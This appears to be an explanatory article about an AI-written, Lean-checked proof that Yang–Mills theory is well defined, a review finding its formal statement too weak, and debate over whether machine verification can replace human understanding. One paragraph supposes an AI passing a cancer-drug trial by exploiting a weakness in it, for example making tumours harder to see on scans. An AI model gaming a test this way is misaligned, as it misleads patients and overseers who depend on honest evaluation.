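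This review found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. For example, a theorem that only requires some quantum theory in four dimensions to satisfy the standard axioms could be proved with a theory of particles that never interact, and mathematicians have known of such theories for decades. Lean could not have found the fault, because the original proof was a valid proof of the weaker statement. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

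Douglas and colleagues also criticised the submission for not properly crediting the earlier work the construction builds on. Missing credits make a proof harder to understand, even when the theorem is true, because readers can't easily tell which ideas are new or where to find a fuller explanation of the old ones.

Many researchers objected that the committee kept the material private while it worked. The committee released the Lean proof in November and the rest of the material, marked as unassessed, on 25 November. Since then, outsiders have been able to test both the committee's judgement and OpenAI's.

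### A proof about a theory of nature

No physical theory can be verified as thoroughly as a machine-checked proof. Experimenters test a theory in a limited number of situations and with limited precision, so it may fail somewhere they haven't looked, as Newton's law did for starlight. A proof establishes its statement for every case the statement covers, including those nobody will ever examine. The remaining doubts are about the checker, the definitions and the axioms of mathematics, and people can examine each separately.

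However, a proof can't show that nature obeys the theory. A proof checker could confirm today that, under Newton's law, a planet attracted only by the Sun stays in a fixed ellipse. That proof is valid, but the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit showed that the Sun's gravity doesn't exactly follow the law it assumes.

In the same way, the Yang–Mills proof shows that a theory makes mathematical sense. Pure Yang–Mills theory can't describe the real strong force by itself, because it leaves out quarks, which protons contain. Physicists accept the fuller theory, which includes quarks, because its predictions agree with experiments. They relied on it for decades without a proof that it was well defined.

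### Is verification enough?

In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao offered a thought experiment. An AI system produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval, but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it.

Hullman (2026) reports in *Verification Is Not Knowledge* that critics thought Tao had missed the point, since a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome the treatment. They thought that science exists to produce correct results, and that insisting that humans understand them is nostalgia or gatekeeping.

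Medical history gives this view some support. Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* that people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Chess players similarly trust engines whose moves they can't explain, because the engines win. But Carter points out that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, and he worries that results nobody can interpret may never be put to use.

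Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks defenders of understanding lose this argument when they treat understanding as a pleasant state of mind, separate from the cure. She cares more about what happens when something goes wrong. An AI system might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. For example, if researchers judged success by how tumours look on a scan, a drug that made tumours harder to see would do well without helping anyone. Hullman also wants someone to be accountable for a scientific claim, meaning able to explain what it rests on and respond to challenges.

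The certificate in Tao's example is less reassuring than it sounds. A formal proof about a drug would have to start from a mathematical description of the human body, and Lean can't check whether that description is accurate. The evidence that the treatment works would come mainly from the trial.

The critics also chose a patient with little to lose, for whom a well-run trial may be all the evidence needed. A healthy person deciding whether to take a preventive drug for thirty years has more reason to worry about harms that appear after the trial ends. If they do appear, doctors who know how the drug works will have a better idea of what to look for and which patients to warn. Verification can therefore be enough to decide to use a result now, but understanding helps people extend the result to new cases and fix it when it fails.

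Understanding matters even in pure mathematics, where a checked proof won't fail in this way. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher describes reading another of OpenAI's proofs, which has long stretches of routine preparation and introduces its key idea deep in the text without explanation. The proof was also checked in Lean, but the researcher writes that this "doesn't give me any understanding". Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, discusses Tao's similar view that mathematicians learn a lot on the way to an answer, including from dead ends. An AI system that goes straight to the answer leaves them without that knowledge, and Schliesser expects this to make later answers harder to check. His point is weaker for individual steps, which Lean can check, but somebody still has to know a field well to notice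 that a formal statement is slightly too weak.

### Authors who can't explain their papers

The same dispute affects how researchers publish. Hullman reports that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich has written that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, increasingly receives work from people who seem unlikely to have the expertise to understand their own claims. Many people replied by asking why that matters if a computer can verify the claims. Hullman suggested that peer reviewers save their expert judgement for papers that aren't flagged as heavily AI-written. Some saw her suggestion as an obstacle to finding the truth, and it could indeed leave a correct proof unread because an AI system wrote it up.

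A conference could instead ask every author to explain their work on video. An author could then submit a proof that a machine found, as long as the author understood it. This would fit Hullman's idea of accountability better, but the test would be imperfect because an author can rehearse a script and viewers can't interrupt with questions.

### Machine-made and uncheckable

A machine wrote the Yang–Mills proof, and anyone with a suitable computer can check it. People wrote the original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete, which fills more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of articles, and hardly anyone has read all of it. The individual steps of Axiom's machine-written version are much easier to check. So whether a machine wrote a proof doesn't determine whether it can be checked.

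Machines can also find mistakes in human work. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague built from 50 unpublished research problems. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get nearly 90% of them right. When they gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed to subtle errors in those solutions. It had answered 49 of the 50 correctly. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now has the model look for errors in his old papers.

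So if AI answers differ in kind from scientific theories, it can't be only because a machine produced them. The same language model could write a Lean proof and then estimate how much a drug will help one patient. A computer can check the proof, but not the estimate, because no agreed set of definitions and axioms determines how that patient will respond.
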